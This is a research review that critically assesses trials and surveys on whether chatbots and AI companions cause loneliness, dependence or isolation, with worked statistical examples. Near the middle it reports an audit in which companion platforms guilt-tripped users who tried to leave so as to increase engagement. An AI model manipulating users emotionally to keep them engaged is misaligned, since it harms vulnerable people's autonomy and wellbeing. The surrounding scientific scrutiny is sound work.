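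*Patient Engagement with Conversational Agents in Health Applications 2016–2022* found only 14 randomized trials of health chatbots and signs that trials with poor results had gone unpublished. The review suggests that developers may be reluctant to share their results, although a lack of published trials could also mean that nobody ran them. *Digital mental health tools for use by individuals in opioid use recovery* (D'Arcey, Zedan and colleagues, 2026) found 21 commercial apps and devices for people recovering from opioid addiction, of which only eight had a peer-reviewed evaluation. The lack of published harms for the other 13 is not evidence that they are safe.

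Egger's test is little help in finding suppressed evidence of dependence or isolation, because it needs a set of trials that all measured the same outcome, and hardly any chatbot trials have measured either.

### The case for developers' own trials

Often, only the developer could have run the trial. Neither version of Woebot in the company's trial was available to the public, so outsiders could not have tested them without the company's help. Developers also have the logs, the engineers and a reason to spend money on the question. But better-funded companies don't necessarily do more testing. Castro's *Top-funded companies offering digital health interventions* found no relationship between the funding of leading companies in digital depression care and the amount of scientific evidence they had produced.

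Trials linked to a company do sometimes report unwelcome results. Fang and colleagues, whose team included OpenAI researchers, reported that people who used ChatGPT more tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. One of the Headspace trials compared the app's meditations with sham ones in the same interface, which would have been hard to arrange without the company's cooperation. The trial found no difference in critical thinking or mindfulness between the two groups. The Therabot team published how many times its staff had to correct the chatbot.

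*Public availability of evidence-based mental health apps* found a smaller average effect in trials of publicly available apps (0.33 SD) than in trials of other apps (0.45 SD). If commercial interests greatly inflated results, one might expect the opposite. This is weak evidence against such inflation, because a university can give an app away and a company can withdraw one.

Independent researchers can neglect harms too. In the review of back pain trials, 80% of research teams declared no conflict of interest, but only 47% of the trials documented adverse events.

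Developers can also hand over parts of a trial to outsiders. In the Woebot trial, an outside firm, Lindus Health, recruited the participants and randomly assigned them to groups. *Clinical and Cost-Effectiveness of PSYCHOnlineTHERAPY* describes a German trial of combined online and face-to-face therapy in which more of the work was handed over. Researchers at Ulm University had helped to develop the treatment, so they left the evaluation to the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg.

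### What a reader can check

The first check is whether the researchers registered the trial before they recruited anyone. The Woebot team's registration appeared on 17 July 2023, 11 weeks before recruitment began on 4 October. A registration dated after the last measurement offers little protection, because the researchers could have seen the results before they named their outcomes. In Linardon and colleagues' analysis of the quality of app trials, the odds that a trial was preregistered rose by about 27% a year. But fewer than a fifth of the trials were replications, so readers often can't compare a developer's result with anyone else's.

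The outcomes in the registration should match those in the published report. Public registries usually keep earlier versions of each entry, which show whether and when the researchers changed the main outcome. A change before anyone joined the trial is usually harmless. If a trial registered a loneliness scale and the report never mentions it, readers should ask the researchers for the result. Many trials do well on this check. *Efficacy of Digital Health Interventions for Insomnia* rated 29 of 44 trials as having a low risk of selective reporting.

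It also matters who held and analysed the data. The Woebot report lists three people who did the formal analysis, all company employees. The study's statistician did not know which group participants were in, which limits one source of bias. But the data are confidential, and anyone who wants to check the analysis needs the data owner's approval. A stronger arrangement would give outside researchers the raw scores and the logs, with names removed.

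Readers should also find out who could have stopped publication. Sohn and colleagues state that their funder had no role in the analysis or the decision to submit the review for publication. The Woebot report has no such statement, and all its authors worked for the funder. When academics test a company's product, the best sign of independence is a contract that lets them publish without the company's consent.

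Conflict-of-interest statements are a good place to start, but they can omit relevant ties. *CONSORT-SPI 2018 Explanation and Elaboration*, a reporting guideline for trials of social and psychological treatments, recommends disclosing more than financial interests. Researchers should say whether the developer helped to design the trial, deliver the treatment, assess the outcomes or interpret the data. They should also disclose any legal rights in the treatment and close ties to the developer, such as having been the developer's student. Authors' affiliations can provide further information. One of the eight authors of Sohn and colleagues' review worked at NAVER Cloud, part of a South Korean technology company, although the authors declared no competing interests. That declaration may well be right, but readers can consider the affiliation when they assess the review.

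## Trials that set out to measure dependence

Three trials published in 2025 measured dependence, or something close to it, as a main outcome. They lasted three or four weeks and asked people to talk to a chatbot for roughly five to ten minutes a day. None of the papers' latest versions reports that the assigned chatbot made people lonelier on average. But one trial found that people felt sadder about parting from a warm, friendly chatbot than from a cold one.

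### ChatGPT every day for 28 days

Fang and colleagues randomly assigned 981 adults to one of nine ways of using ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for a month. One group typed, one spoke with a professional-sounding voice, and one spoke with a more expressive voice. Within each group, some people chose their own topics, some received a daily personal prompt (such as reflecting on what they were most grateful for), and some received a daily impersonal prompt (such as how historical events shaped modern technology). The average participant used ChatGPT for 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours in total. The heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day.

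The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported several differences between the assigned groups. People who spoke to ChatGPT ended the month less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. People with personal prompts ended it slightly lonelier, but less dependent, than people who chose their own topics. The October 2025 version reports no significant effect of the assigned conditions, but it still links heavier voluntary use to worse outcomes.

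The difference may arise because the first analysis adjusted for how long people used ChatGPT each day, which the assigned condition had affected. People with the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day and people who typed averaged 4.4, so someone who typed for six minutes was an unusually keen user, while someone who used the voice for six minutes was typical. If keen users tend to be lonelier, the adjustment would make the voice look protective even if it had no effect on loneliness. Comparing everyone by assigned group, regardless of usage, avoids this problem.

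The March version also reported that loneliness and contact with other people both fell slightly across the whole sample. Neither change is good evidence about ChatGPT's effects, because every participant had it. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the time of year could have caused both changes. Without a comparison group that lacked ChatGPT, the trial also could not have detected a harm common to all nine conditions. Woebot's comparison of its own two chatbots had the same limitation.

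### What the link with heavy use means

In the March version, people who used ChatGPT longer ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. The trial did not assign participants to use it for five minutes or for 25, so ChatGPT may have caused these outcomes, or people who were having a bad month may have turned to it more.

*Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy* (2025), a commentary on the March version, considers the second explanation more plausible because most participants spent little time with ChatGPT. It gives the example of Jonny, an imaginary heavy user whose loneliness score falls from the maximum of 32 to 22. Jonny would still be lonelier than most people at the end, so the commentary argues that the analysis would link his heavy use with loneliness despite the improvement.

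That example doesn't work, because Fang and colleagues adjusted for each person's starting score. Loneliness was very stable over the month, so someone who started at 32 would typically have ended at about 30. Jonny's final score of 22 would be eight points better than expected, which would make heavy use of ChatGPT look helpful.

The commentary's broader objection still holds. Adjusting for starting scores can't account for later events. If a participant's relationship ended in week two, the break-up could increase both their loneliness and their use of ChatGPT, and the added loneliness would appear to be an effect of that use. Starting scores are also imprecise, so adjusting for them removes only part of the difference between people who were already lonely and people who were not.

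The commentary also argues that the impersonal conversations would have been a better comparison group, because people who chose their own topics could also talk about personal matters. It calls the effects too small to matter much in daily life, but it does not treat the trial as proof of safety, since four weeks is too short for entrenched dependence to develop and vulnerable people may respond differently. It recommends that a future trial assign the amount of use at random.

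*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined another outcome from the same trial. Before and after the 28 days, participants said whether they would choose to talk to an AI, a human or both about personal issues. Preferences shifted towards AI and away from people, but only when the conversations turned personal. This could be an early step towards isolation, although a stated preference does not show that participants saw less of their friends.

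The same paper describes two experiments in which 944 people talked about an emotional experience for five minutes, either with an AI or with a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of the AI group and 45.5% of the human group said they would choose an AI next time. Shi and colleagues conclude that contact with AI makes people more likely to choose it again. But the group sizes in their analysis imply that about 68% of the AI group and 62% of the human group had preferred an AI before the conversation. The AI conversation therefore raised that share by only about two percentage points, while the conversation with a stranger lowered it by about 17, which accounts for most of the gap.

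### Warmer and colder chatbots

Kirk and colleagues varied how hard a chatbot tried to befriend its user. They trained a "steering vector", a set of numbers that they could add to the internal activity of Llama 3.1, an AI model whose inner workings are open to researchers. Adding the vector made the chatbot joke, claim feelings and experiences, confide in users and show an interest in them, while subtracting it made the chatbot cold and formal. The team made five versions, with strengths from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest).

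The main trial assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The team also randomly assigned them to discuss either their emotional lives or UK policy, and to use a chatbot that did or did not remember earlier conversations. Of those who started, 91% reached the final session, and dropout did not differ between the groups. The team mainly compared the two warm versions with the two cold ones, so this trial had no group without a chatbot either.

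Kirk and colleagues wanted to know whether "liking" and "wanting" would diverge, as they do in addiction, when someone craves a drug more and more but enjoys it less. They measured liking by asking participants after every conversation how engaging and likeable the chatbot was, on scales from 0 to 100. They measured wanting by asking at the end of each week how far participants agreed with a single statement, "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week."

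In the first session, participants rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the warm chatbots had fallen and ratings of the cold ones had risen. Participants never found the warm chatbots significantly more helpful.

Sadness, by contrast, rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster with the warmer ones. It was 6 points higher on average with the warm chatbots. Over the same period, people felt less and less understood by the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues find this combination worrying because in a healthy friendship the excitement may fade, but the sense of being understood should grow.

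The rise in sadness is harder to interpret than the average difference. In the first three weeks, "finished this week" meant a break for the weekend. Most of the rise occurred in the fourth week, when it meant the end of daily access, so participants may have been reacting to the ending rather than growing steadily more attached. Sadness is also an indirect measure of wanting. The trial asked more directly whether participants wished to talk to the chatbot between sessions. A score combining that question with one about using the chatbot's advice differed by only 2.7 points between the warm and cold versions.

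Attachment was strongest at moderate warmth, around +0.5, and the warmest version put some people off. The team also scored 100 AI models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that newer models tended to be warmer. The median model from 2025 was equivalent to a setting of about +0.28, not far below the level that produced the most attachment.

### The goodbye test

People's reported feelings may not match what they do, so the researchers added a behavioural test. At the end of the trial, they told participants that the servers would be shutting down. Participants could say goodbye to their chatbot or leave immediately. The pay was the same either way, so saying goodbye took extra time but earned nothing more.

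About 44% said goodbye. Their average sadness score was 65.6, compared with 35.9 among those who left without doing so, which suggests that the goodbye test and the sadness question measured something similar. But people are often polite to machines, and saying goodbye takes little effort. The warm and cold groups did not differ significantly in how many people said goodbye, partly because many people also said it to the coldest chatbot. At that setting, 15.8% of those who said goodbye felt more negative about the chatbot afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other settings.

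The test shows that many people will spend a little time saying goodbye to a chatbot after a month of conversations. The trial ended at that point, so it didn't measure whether they missed the chatbot the next day.

### Whether the "dependency profile" is dependence

Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by the direction in which their liking and their sadness had changed.

| | Sadness at parting rose | Sadness at parting fell |
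|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% ("dependency") | 18.1% |

The number needed to harm, meaning how many people must be exposed for one more person to be affected, was 23 for warm chatbots compared with cold ones and 23 for emotional conversations compared with political ones. It was 11 for emotional conversations with a warm chatbot compared with political conversations with a cold one.

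These numbers are less precise than they look. The team used one-sided tests, which check for an effect only in the expected direction. With the usual two-sided tests, the range for warm chatbots is from about one extra case in every 12 people to none. The combined result is firmer, ranging from roughly one extra case in every 7 people to one in every 34.

The dependency label is a bigger problem than the precision of the estimate. The profile depends only on the direction of each change, so a participant whose liking slipped from 80 to 79 while their sadness rose from 5 to 8 would count as showing signs of dependency. The researchers separately checked the size of the changes, but the 23.0% includes changes of any size. The definition does not require that a person needs the chatbot, has tried to cut down or has suffered harm.

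The table gives another reason for doubt. Sadness rose in 68.2% of participants and liking fell in 41.1%. If the two changes were unrelated, about 28% of participants would have been in the "dependency" cell by chance, but fewer were. In this sample, liking and sadness tended to move together rather than separate as the theory predicts.

The comparison between warm and cold chatbots avoids that objection, since coincidence would affect both groups. But warm chatbots started out more appealing and became less so, while cold ones became more appealing. More people with warm chatbots therefore came to like their chatbot less, which would put more of these people in the "dependency" cell even if warmth had no effect on how their sadness changed.

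The figures for the combined exposure imply that the profile fitted about 27% of people who had emotional conversations with a warm chatbot and about 18% of those who discussed UK policy with a deliberately cold one. It is hard to believe that nearly a fifth of the second group were becoming dependent.

De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, lists four ordinary signs of attachment: wanting to stay close, turning to the other for comfort, feeling secure enough to explore the world, and distress at separation. On that view, sadness at parting is a normal part of any bond, including good ones, and "fading novelty with growing sadness at parting" would describe the profile better than "dependency". The profile may still be an early stage of dependence, and the randomized difference of about nine percentage points for the combined exposure is a good reason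 to check.

### Health after a month, and one session compared with twenty

Warm chatbots made people feel slightly better straight after a conversation, but the benefit shrank over the month. By the end, the warm and cold groups differed by 0.00 SD (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) in emotional health, a measure combining wellbeing, depression and anxiety. In social health, which combined loneliness and contact with others, the difference was 0.04 SD in favour of the warm chatbots (−0.02 to 0.10).

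These narrow intervals are good evidence that a month with a warm chatbot does little harm to the average person's health compared with a cold one. They are weaker evidence about the effects of a year. A loss of 0.05 SD in four weeks would grow to 0.65 SD over 52 weeks if it continued at the same rate. The trial found no sign of such a loss, but it could not have ruled one out.

People who discussed their emotions ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed policy, by 0.06 SD (0.01 to 0.11). To find out whether emotional conversations had done harm, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with 1,506 people in a second study, who had a single session with one of the same chatbots and answered another survey about five weeks later. The policy group had improved relative to them, and the emotional group was about the same. The researchers suggest that emotional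 conversations were more a missed opportunity than a direct harm.

Several effects appeared only in the study with repeated sessions:

| Outcome (scales from 0 to 100) | Warm minus cold, four weeks of sessions | Warm minus cold, one session |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | +1.3 (not significant) |
| Belief that AI really is conscious | +4.9 | +0.9 (not significant) |

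The level of warmth also affected who said goodbye after a month of sessions, but not after a single session. These results suggest that even a four-week trial can detect effects that a single session misses, which supports running longer trials.

The comparison is limited because nobody randomly assigned people to one session or a month of them. Both groups came from the same recruitment pool, but people who sign up for daily conversations may already be more interested in AI. Within each study, assignment to a warm or cold chatbot was random, so the figure of 5.8 is an effect of warmth. It is less certain that the difference between 5.8 and 1.3 comes from the number of sessions.

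The timing also differed, because the repeated group answered these questions on the last day of the trial and the single-session group answered them weeks after their only conversation. Any effect of a single session might have faded by then, so the table may partly compare recent impressions with old ones. The goodbye test is fairer in this respect because both groups took it straight after talking to the chatbot. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month, which implies that about 28% said goodbye after one session and 44% after many. Self-selection could still explain some of that gap.

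### Replika against word games

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) included a control group with no assigned chatbot. The study randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing the New York Times word games Wordle, Connections and the Mini Crossword. Participants sent time-stamped screenshots as proof, and on average they completed the task on 6.6 days a week. The analysis covers the 155 people who finished.

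Replika had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or how people rated the task's impact on their relationships. With 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 SD, close to a medium-sized effect. The result makes a large average effect within three weeks unlikely, but the trial could easily have missed a small one.

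The groups did differ on one measure, a three-item scale of wanting company, support or someone to talk to. The Replika group scored higher on days 7 and 14 (1.95 compared with 1.46 on day 7, on a scale from 1 to 5), but by day 21 the difference was no longer significant. Guingrich and Graziano interpret the higher scores as a greater desire to connect with other people. But the scale doesn't distinguish wanting company from people from wanting it from Replika, so the scores might equally reflect a wish to talk to Replika, or a need that Replika had stirred up but not met.

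The researchers also found that people who saw Replika as more humanlike said it affected their relationships more, mostly for the better. This is a correlation within the Replika group, and both measures are self-reported. People with more signs of vulnerability, such as loneliness and low self-esteem, did not report a greater impact than the rest, but this offers limited reassurance because only 31 vulnerable people were included in the comparison.

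Four weeks after the trial, the team asked participants whether they had carried on.

| | Replika (65 people) | Word games (65 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Continued after the trial | 14 (22%) | 40 (62%) |
| Still doing it four weeks later | 6 (9%) | 26 (40%) |

The researchers conclude that Replika was no more habit-forming than the games and, if anything, less so. This conclusion is well supported as a claim about continued use, and it counts against the fear that a few weeks with a companion chatbot will hook most people who try one.

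Continued use is a poor measure of dependence. Someone may do Wordle every morning for years without needing it or being upset when they miss a day. The games are also a demanding comparison because they offer a new puzzle each day, which is why many people play them. Some participants may have played them before the trial.

A search for dependence would have to focus on the six people who were still using Replika, and the survey did not measure whether they felt distressed without it. Six out of 65 is also an imprecise estimate, compatible with a rate of continued use anywhere from about 4% to 19%. Nobody in the trial had sought out a companion. De Freitas cites research in which existing Replika users said they would mourn losing their companion more than losing any other technology they were asked about, though less than losing a pet.

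Commercial apps may also try harder to keep people than a research chatbot does. De Freitas describes an audit of five major companion platforms. When users tried to leave, all five used emotional manipulation, such as making them feel guilty for neglecting the chatbot, and these tactics increased engagement. Kirk and colleagues' results may therefore understate the pull of such apps.

### Trials from 2026

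A more recent trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to go without AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services, and the team checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for work and practical tasks.

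Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, and the gap was 0.16 SD two weeks after the break ended. The two-week group also reported meeting people in person more often. Some participants said they asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from ChatGPT. If the result is right, ordinary use of an assistant can make people slightly lonelier even when they are not looking for company.

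The effect was larger among people who had had their ChatGPT accounts for longer, while daily time spent with AI made no difference. One would expect this pattern from a harm that builds up slowly. But account age was not randomly assigned, and early adopters may differ from other users in other ways.

The trial also offers some evidence against widespread emotional dependence. Two weeks without AI did not significantly affect participants' emotional state, so the average user does not seem to have suffered much from losing it. However, Zhao and colleagues accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so anyone who could not face two weeks without ChatGPT could decline. Two weeks after the break, problematic use was 0.12 SD lower in the two-week group, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.079).

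Other features of the trial may also have affected its results. Participants knew whether they had given up AI for one day or two weeks, and some may have expected to feel better for it. The bonus for complying was $80 in the two-week group and $5.71 in the one-day group. This difference may help explain why 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the end, compared with 14% of the two-week group. The researchers adjusted for the dropouts and got similar results.

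In another 2026 trial, students texted every day with either a randomly chosen fellow student or a supportive chatbot. Only texting with the student significantly reduced loneliness, according to 404 Media. The chatbot did not make loneliness worse. De Freitas notes that the student pairs had first met briefly in person, which may have given them an advantage, and that it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author, says in UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* that students have many chances to meet people and that a chatbot might do more for isolated older adults.

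### From early signs to lasting harm

These trials can show that a design choice, such as a warmer manner, changes how people feel about a chatbot within a month. They are less able to show later effects, partly because measurement ended early in most of them.

| Trial | What the team assigned | Compared with | Sign of dependence | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 28 days of ChatGPT | Other ways of using ChatGPT | Dependence and problematic-use scales | Last day of use |
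| Kirk and colleagues | Four weeks with a warm chatbot | A cold chatbot | Sadness at parting, goodbye test | Last day of use |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 21 days of Replika | Word games | Carrying on afterwards | Four weeks later |
| Zhao and colleagues | 14 days without AI | One day without AI | Problematic use | Two weeks after the break |

Participants also spent little time with the chatbots. In the first three trials, a typical participant used the chatbot for about two to four hours in total, even less than the roughly six hours people spent with Therabot.

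Guingrich and Graziano summarise a five-week trial by Chandra and colleagues in which 89 people used a chatbot for at least ten minutes a day to talk about social and emotional matters, while 60 used AI and the internet as usual. Attachment to the chatbot rose in the first group, but dependency did not. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed up the same people a year later to find which of their earlier characteristics and motives predicted problematic use.

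This is the right kind of question, but identifying what predicts later problems doesn't show what the five assigned weeks caused. By the follow-up, participants had been free to use any chatbot as much as they liked for most of a year. Even a comparison of the original groups, with 89 people in one and 60 in the other, would probably detect only a difference of about half a standard deviation or more.

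An early sign could also predict harm fairly well and still be wrong about most of the people who show it. Suppose that 230 of 1,000 new users fit Kirk and colleagues' profile after four weeks, and that 20 of the 1,000 have a serious problem a year later. If 15 of those 20 came from the 230, people with the profile would have ten times the risk of everyone else. Yet 215 of the 230, or 93%, would not have a serious problem.

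A number needed to harm of 23 means that warm chatbots would give about 43 more people in every 1,000 the profile. Four weeks of data can't show whether the profile itself leads to later problems or only marks people who were already at risk. If it leads to later problems, the same invented figures would mean two or three more people in every 1,000 with a serious problem after a year. If it is only a marker, warm chatbots might cause no extra problems.

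## Longer studies of isolation and belief distortion

Several research teams have followed chatbot users for about a year, which is long enough for isolation to build up slowly. None of them randomly assigned people to use a chatbot for the whole year, so people who were already lonely or unwell may have been more likely to use one. The evidence on delusions is weaker still and comes mostly from patient records, case reports and news stories.

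### How a helpful chatbot can look harmful

Suppose 200 of 1,000 people are very lonely, and 40% of them start using a companion chatbot, compared with 10% of everyone else. That makes 160 users, 80 of whom are very lonely. If the chatbot then relieves the loneliness of 20 of those 80 and harms nobody, 38% of users will still be very lonely, compared with 14% of non-users. A survey at that point would find loneliness more than twice as common among users, even though the chatbot had only reduced it.

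This is reverse causation, in which loneliness leads to chatbot use rather than resulting from it. Lonely people have reason to use chatbots, which are available at any hour and let them discuss the same problem as often as they like. For *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 users of companion chatbots. One liked that the chatbot "responds instantly and never judges". Another had lost a partner and then gave a celebrity character on Character.AI the role of girlfriend. That person might appear in a survey as a lonely chatbot user, although the loss came before the chatbot relationship.

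### Companionship and wellbeing on Character.AI

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom also donated chat histories, for *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025, later published in *Nature Human Behaviour*). About 12% of participants named companionship as their main reason for using chatbots. They scored lower than other users on a combined measure of life satisfaction, mood, loneliness, social support and belonging (coefficient −0.48, confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25).

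People who used chatbots more intensely had higher wellbeing overall. But among people who mainly wanted companionship, those who used chatbots most intensely or confided in them most had especially low wellbeing. When the team instead identified companionship users by how they described their relationship with the chatbot, these users still had lower wellbeing than other users, but the gap did not clearly vary with how intensely they used the chatbot or how much they confided in it.

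The main weakness is that the survey took place only once, and Zhang and colleagues list reverse causation among its limitations. The gap also shrinks, to a coefficient of −0.22 (−0.44 to 0.00), in a model that includes the number of close friends and relatives but leaves out intensity of use. Companionship users may be worse off partly because they have fewer people to confide in, although leaving out intensity could also have changed the result.

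Half of the survey's participants had used Character.AI for more than a year, but length of use made practically no difference to wellbeing (0.01, from −0.07 to 0.08). This is only weak evidence against a steady decline in wellbeing with use, since people who felt worse may have quit before the survey.

In Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), Diyi Yang, whose lab ran the study, says that in many cases people "actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". The survey can't show that, because it did not measure people's loneliness before they started using AI companions.

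*Chatbot Companionship* (2024), an earlier survey of regular companion chatbot users, found hardly any link between loneliness and amount of use. Loneliness correlated at 0.10 with session length, which accounted for about 1% of the variation in loneliness, and did not correlate significantly with how often people used the chatbot. Neuroticism, a tendency to worry and feel distressed, correlated with loneliness at 0.53 and accounted for about 28% of the variation. Researchers who want to measure a chatbot's effect on loneliness have to separate it from much stronger influences such as neuroticism.

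### A year of surveys in four countries

Repeated surveys can show whether isolation or chatbot use came first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed 2,149 adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia up to four times over 12 months. Each time, participants said how emotionally isolated they had felt over the past four months and how often they had used chatbots for social purposes, including conversation, companionship and advice on life decisions. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that between 26% and 30% of participants at each survey said they had used chatbots socially.

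People who felt more isolated at one survey tended to use chatbots more four months later. People who increased their use also tended to feel more isolated four months after that. Folk described both effects as small in 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. On the study's broader measure of social connection, low connection predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict lower connection.

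Researchers call this a cross-lagged analysis. In its basic form, they predict each person's isolation from that person's isolation and chatbot use at the previous survey, and then do the same for chatbot use:

isolation now = a × earlier isolation + b × earlier use + error

use now = c × earlier use + d × earlier isolation + error

If b is above zero, then among people who were equally isolated in January, those who used chatbots more that month tended to be more isolated in May. Comparing people with the same starting point removes the simplest form of reverse causation.

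The basic form can still go wrong when people have lasting differences. Suppose that chatbot use and isolation have no effect on each other, but that some people are permanently more prone to both. One answer about isolation measures this proneness imperfectly, because everyone has good and bad months. Say that isolation and use correlate at 0.2 whichever surveys one compares, and that isolation at one survey correlates at 0.5 with isolation at the next. With everything measured in standard deviations, the analysis gives

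b = (0.2 − 0.5 × 0.2) / (1 − 0.2²) ≈ 0.10

If chatbot use is equally changeable, d is also about 0.10. The analysis would then find effects in both directions although neither exists.

With a steadier measure, one that correlates at 0.9 from one survey to the next, b falls to about 0.02 while d stays at 0.10. Low connection would then appear to increase chatbot use, and chatbot use would appear to have almost no effect on connection, as in Folk and Dunn's results for the broader measure.

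A more refined version of the method compares people with their own average to test whether someone who uses chatbots more than usual is more isolated than usual four months later. This removes the effect of permanent differences between people. Folk and Dunn describe their results in terms of increases in use, which suggests they used this method. If so, the two measures must have differed for another reason. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests that social connection is a stable part of how people see themselves, so a few months with a chatbot are more likely to change passing feelings than self-image.

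Neither version can account for other things that change during the year. Someone sliding into depression might talk to a chatbot more in spring and feel more isolated by summer, and the depression could explain both. Folk told 404 Media that he wouldn't call the pattern a spiral because of possibilities like this. Participants did report major life events, such as moves and break-ups. Break-ups tended to be followed by lower social connection but not by more chatbot use, which counts a little against the idea that upheavals drive both. But a gradual depression would not show up in reports of such events.

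Only 979 people (46%) completed all four surveys, and the most isolated may have dropped out at a different rate from the rest. The isolation result also comes from a single survey question. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. Their study is still the best evidence so far that social chatbot use might slightly increase feelings of isolation over several months, and it gives no sign of a large average effect.

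### Reddit posts before and after joining a Replika forum

Yuan and colleagues collected Reddit posts by 3,451 Replika users from the year before and the year after they first posted on a Replika forum, to look for changes in what they wrote. They identified these users by phrases such as "my Replika". The main analysis matched 1,984 of them with people whose earlier posting habits, vocabulary and signs of distress were similar. One comparison group used forums about chatbots such as ChatGPT, a second used forums about voice assistants such as Alexa, and a third did not post about AI assistants.

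The team then used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change among Replika users:

effect = (Replika users after − before) − (comparison group after − before)

This removes lasting differences between the groups, as well as anything that affected both equally, such as a lonely winter.

Software classified each post by whether its language resembled posts from forums about loneliness, depression or suicidal thoughts. The share of posts classified as lonely rose more among Replika users, by 0.44 to 0.58 percentage points depending on the comparison group. For suicidal thoughts, the extra rise was 0.61 to 1.39 points. The paper also reports relative differences for loneliness of 63% to 106%, which sound much more alarming. Both sets of figures can be right if such posts are rare. For example, a rise from 0.6% to 1.2% of posts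 is a doubling but adds only six posts per thousand.

The method works only if both groups would have changed in the same way without Replika. Yuan and colleagues checked whether the groups had been on similar paths beforehand, but that can't rule out a bereavement or break-up just before someone joined the forum. Replika users also expressed more grief afterwards than two of the comparison groups, and the researchers note that loss is a common reason for adopting a companion. Some users had probably been using Replika for months before their first post, so the "before" year may include some of the chatbot's effects.

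A change in topic could also look like a change in mood. The loneliness classifier correctly labeled about 90% of test posts. Suppose it wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary posts as lonely and 6% of posts about life with Replika. If someone began writing a tenth of their posts about Replika, the share flagged as lonely would rise by 0.5 percentage points even if they felt no lonelier. The effect the study found was about that size.

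The paper argues that randomly assigning people to a companion chatbot would be neither practical nor ethical. Guingrich and Graziano did this for three weeks, although a year-long trial would be harder. But the people in their trial had not sought out a companion, while the Reddit study covers people who chose Replika and were attached enough to write about it. If companion chatbots do isolate people, one would expect to see it in these users.

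### Problematic use a year later

*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* followed up with participants in Chandra and colleagues' five-week experiment in 2024. A year later, 114 of the 149 answered questions about problematic use, such as whether AI interfered with their sleep or tasks. The average score was 1.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and only seven people scored above the midpoint.

Participants who wanted more company, escape from stress, entertainment or practical help from AI in 2024 tended to have more problematic use in 2025. Loneliness in 2024 had almost no correlation with problematic use in 2025 (0.03), but loneliness in 2025 correlated with it at 0.29. These results don't fit a simple account in which loneliness leads to problematic use. Problematic use may have made people lonelier, or something during the year may have caused both. With 114 participants, however, the true correlation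 between loneliness in 2024 and later problematic use could be as high as about 0.2.

The study's main weakness is that it measured problematic use only once. Someone who scored high in 2025 may have scored just as high in 2024, so the study can't show that anybody got worse. It also found that people who used AI more for emotional purposes, such as managing their feelings, tended to score much higher on problematic use (a correlation of 0.69). Some of that link is built into the questionnaires, because the scale for problematic use includes turning to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety.

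The people who dropped out were probably at higher risk. In 2024, 74% of them had reported a mental health condition, compared with 47% of those who stayed. Among those who stayed, the share rose to 68% over the year, but the rise was not linked to problematic use or to how often people used AI.

At follow-up, participants who had spent five weeks having emotional conversations with AI did not differ clearly in dependence or problematic use from those who had used AI as usual. The emotional-conversation group was somewhat lonelier (p = 0.024), but the difference was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

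| Study | Design | People | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | One survey, with some donated chats | 1,131 | Lower wellbeing among companionship users | No measurement before use began |
| Folk and Dunn | Up to four surveys over 12 months | 2,149 | More use predicted slightly more isolation, but not lower connection | Other changes in people's lives |
| Yuan and colleagues | Posts from a year before and a year after | 1,984 Replika users | More language about loneliness and suicidal thoughts | Events that led people to Replika |
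| *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* | Survey a year after an experiment | 114 | Stronger motives predicted more problematic use | Outcome measured only once |

Three of the four studies link some form of chatbot use with loneliness or lower wellbeing. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because people in all of them chose how much to use a chatbot over the longer term. If distress drives people to chatbots, it would push all of these results in the same direction.

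### Less loneliness, or no change

Other studies have found that chatbots help. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants talked to a chatbot every day for a week, and their loneliness fell by about 0.2 SD on average after each session. Loneliness also fell over the week in the control group, perhaps because daily check-ins from researchers felt caring, but the chatbot group still did better on most days. The analysis included only people who completed all seven days, so it excludes anyone who disliked the experience and left.

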